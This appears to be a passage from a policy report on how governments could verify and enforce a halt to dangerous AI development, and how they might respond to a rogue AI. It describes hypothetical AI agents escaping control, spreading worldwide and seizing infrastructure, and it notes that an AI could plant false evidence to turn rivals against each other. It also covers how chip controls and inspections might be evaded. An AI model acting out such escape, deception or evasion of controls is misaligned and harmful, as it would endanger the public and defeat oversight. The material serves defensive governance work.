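The plan concentrates on training because inference is much harder to police. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest cluster that the treaty leaves uninspected, 16 H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That cluster could run one of the largest downloadable models, whose weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. If such a model were dangerous, governments would have to find and watch even smaller clusters all over the world.

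Deleting the model would not reassure anyone, because even an honest developer could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained. During training, developers spread copies of the weights over many machines and save snapshots.

This plan is therefore not an off-switch for existing AI. It would be much less disruptive than one, because workers, hospitals and armed forces would keep their present tools, although investors would still lose the growth they have paid for. But it works only if governments act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett's definition includes models that can greatly speed up development of a dangerous successor. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, governments have very little time left.

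### Fifteen ways to lose the chance

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or large gains from running models for longer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of an AI that can keep itself running without people |
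| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of the limits on research; society's dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Possible | Tampering with the equipment that monitors chips; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; lack of credible enforcement |

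The five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software. Once people know a better method or have copied a file, no supplier can take it back. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that governments can look for, and a government that refuses inspection today can accept it next year. But a reversible problem can lead to an irreversible one, since a country that kept inspectors out for a year might use that time to train a dangerous model.

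Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Smuggled chips leave few records, and states that expect a ban might build up hidden stocks before it starts. Even a state that declared every chip might struggle to prove it, since other states would suspect it of hiding some on military bases. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct purchases of AI chips by small buyers, who could rent computing from large data centres instead, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection. Both measures would preserve chokepoints that market growth might otherwise remove.

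Political will could fail in several ways. Barnett expects lock-in to make restraint more visibly harmful, and companies to use their growing wealth, and perhaps their own models, to argue against it. The plan also depends on the United States and China getting their allies to join, which will be harder if more countries develop their own AI. The American order that took Fable offline in June 2026 has given other countries a reason to do so.

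Barnett is more hopeful about enforcement, reasoning that leaders worried enough to halt their own AI would also act against a country that broke the rules, with military force in extreme cases. But a government might accept slower economic growth for safety and still refuse to attack a country with nuclear weapons.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. Barnett says that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. Governments might therefore pass a point of no return without noticing, so Barnett concludes that they should act early. This is a good argument for cheap preparations such as a register of chips, which would be useful even if governments never ordered a halt. It is weaker support for the halt itself, which would be expensive and might come years before it was needed.

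### Proving that the chips are off

Any country that stopped its AI would want proof that its rivals had stopped theirs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to provide it. The simplest is to show that the chips have no power. Inspectors can measure the electricity going into a data centre and check its backup generators, and thermal cameras may be able to confirm that the building is cold. If the owner wants to keep other computers running, staff can take the AI chips out of their racks and stack them on a table in front of a camera.

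Proving that working chips are not training a forbidden model is much harder. One method Scher and Thiergart find promising is to divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still answer users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth. But the groups could not efficiently train a large model together, because training requires exchanging far more data. Operators could probably limit the connections this way with minor changes to existing equipment, although new methods of training over slow connections might defeat the limits. Most of the other methods in the survey need years of development.

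The shutdown that is easiest to verify is also the most disruptive, because it turns off useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Barnett treats powering down the chips as a last resort for states that do not trust subtler checks.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures by how ready the technology is. Fifteen face no technological obstacle, including inspecting data centres and confirming that a fab has closed. Another 12 need significant work. The remaining eight have no working prototype, including chips that securely report their own location and software that reveals what a chip is doing.

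One plan, a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips, relies mostly on measures that are already available. Chip factories are few, large and fragile, and rival states could use satellite images and electricity consumption to check that the factories had closed. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even if governments did not restrict existing chips or research.

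That seems too optimistic. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, existing chips could achieve 27 times as much after three years, although a shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow the improvement. The stock of chips has also grown since the proposal appeared in July 2025. At Li's estimated growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a moratorium starting in December 2026 would leave the world with nearly four times as much computing capacity as one starting in July 2025.

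None of these checks would reveal chips that a country never declared, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the fab onwards instead of hunting for secret data centres.

In an emergency, authorities would first have to find the machines running the dangerous AI. Barnett and colleagues think shutting it down would be fairly straightforward if it were confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could stop it if it had spread to large numbers of personal computers. Identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online job markets could slow its spread by making it harder for the AI to rent computers or hire people. But companies would have to set up these checks before the emergency.

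### A simulated attack by AI

RAND has tested how American leaders might handle such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The runs had 50 participants in all: seven current or former senior government leaders, ten other current or former officials, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of top officials that advises the president in a crisis.

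In the first half, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The participants had to recommend a response. The second half was set a week later, and the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

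All four groups got stuck trying to work out who was behind the attack, because the best response to one attacker would have been a serious mistake against another.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
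| An AI outside human control | Cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks |

A government cannot easily mobilise against China while asking for its help. If an AI attacked and the United States blamed China, the two countries whose cooperation matters most for a worldwide shutdown could end up fighting. An AI that understood this could benefit from leaving false evidence. Participants in every run wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, to discuss an AI that had escaped control. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

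The groups also struggled to decide what to switch off. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or what the shutdown would do to the public. Many of the robots and vehicles might be imports, in which case foreign manufacturers would have to help. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate a response. On 11 September 2001, by contrast, air traffic controllers could clear the airspace because they were already in radio contact with the pilots.

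In every run, some participants wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it for cyberdefence. An attack by AI could therefore increase demand for AI while others are trying to shut it down.

According to Smith and colleagues, many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the AI had spread so far. The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, or whether a real government would do better with more time and its full staff. The designers hid the attacker's identity at first, so some of the confusion about who was attacking came from the design. But they did not tell participants how to respond, and four different groups all found they had no plan. The exercise is good evidence of what experienced people would lack if they had to start from nothing.

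Newer exercises in Europe dealt with a more familiar threat, criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Such a model has a known owner who could restrict or withdraw it, but the government would be acting against a product it had supported.

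### Weapons of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three drastic measures the United States could consider if an AI threatened humanity, had spread around the world, and left no time to negotiate. Vermeer, who led RAND's study of how AI might cause human extinction, chose measures that one country might be able to take alone and that could work worldwide. The paper leaves out cutting power to particular data centres, since that would not stop an AI running everywhere.

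One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody can say how well this would work, because buildings block part of the pulse, much equipment has some protection, and the method can't be fully tested without using it. The damage to power grids could leave people less able to fight the AI, especially if the AI had protected machines or backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that if the authorities knew where the AI was, they would do better to cut the power there.

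Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and work together. But engineers designed the internet to survive the loss of many of its parts, and many organisations in different countries run it. Vermeer doubts that the United States could shut it down completely without their help, and a capable AI might find other ways to communicate. Banks, emergency responders and utilities would also lose services they depend on. The shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

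The third option is to fight the AI with other software. One program would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the hostile AI needed. Another would hunt down the AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them. A hunting program restricted tightly enough for people to control might be too weak to defeat the hostile AI, but with more freedom it could become a second AI out of control. The hunting program's main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the hostile AI might be limited to computers it could break into.

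That advantage would disappear if the authorities had already shut down the data centres or the internet. Vermeer suggests using the tools together, with software first, restrictions on the internet next and electromagnetic pulses only if everything else failed. The order matters because each later step would disable some of what the earlier ones need, so a government that panicked and used electromagnetic pulses first could destroy its best remaining defence.

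Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, even if the authorities accept enormous damage. This assessment is preliminary and covers three options in the worst case, so it does not show that people would be helpless against a weaker AI or one that had reached only a few sites. Vermeer recommends above all preventing such an AI from spreading, and also planning joint action with other countries in advance, which would allow more limited responses in each place.

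### How strong are the grounds for optimism?

A planned halt is more likely to succeed than an improvised one, for three main reasons. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, most computing power sits in large data centres that are hard to hide, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of each other's nuclear weapons despite deep distrust.

Chip production is so concentrated that governments would have to watch only a few dozen fabs, which is a strong reason to think they could stop AI from growing. Taiwan's unusual status need not prevent inspections. It is not a party to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips. But closing the fabs would do little against a dangerous model that already existed.

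Large data centres are also easier to find, which would help a shutdown. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Finding most of the chips may not be enough. If the world had 20 million AI chips and inspectors found 99% of them, 200,000 would remain. By Barnett's figures, that is at least twice as many as it takes to train a frontier model, though training one on chips scattered over many hidden sites would be difficult. Running an existing model would be much easier. At 16 chips per copy, the hidden chips could run 12,500 copies.

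Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can agree to intrusive inspections when both want the result. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) each agreed to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years. International inspectors also monitor more than 700 civilian and other declared nuclear facilities, so a worldwide inspection system for large data centres is plausible.

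However, warheads were easier to give up than AI would be. They belonged to governments, earned no money, and could not be copied over a network. START also let each side keep 6,000 deployed warheads, enough to deter the other side even if that side had hidden a few. In a complete AI shutdown, a country that secretly kept one powerful system running might gain a decisive advantage over the others.

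Political will is the largest gap. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. A disaster might change that, but the disaster could itself be caused by an AI that had already spread. The START arms treaty took three years to come into force after the two sides signed it. In RAND's exercise, participants learned of the attack a week before they learned that AI was behind it.
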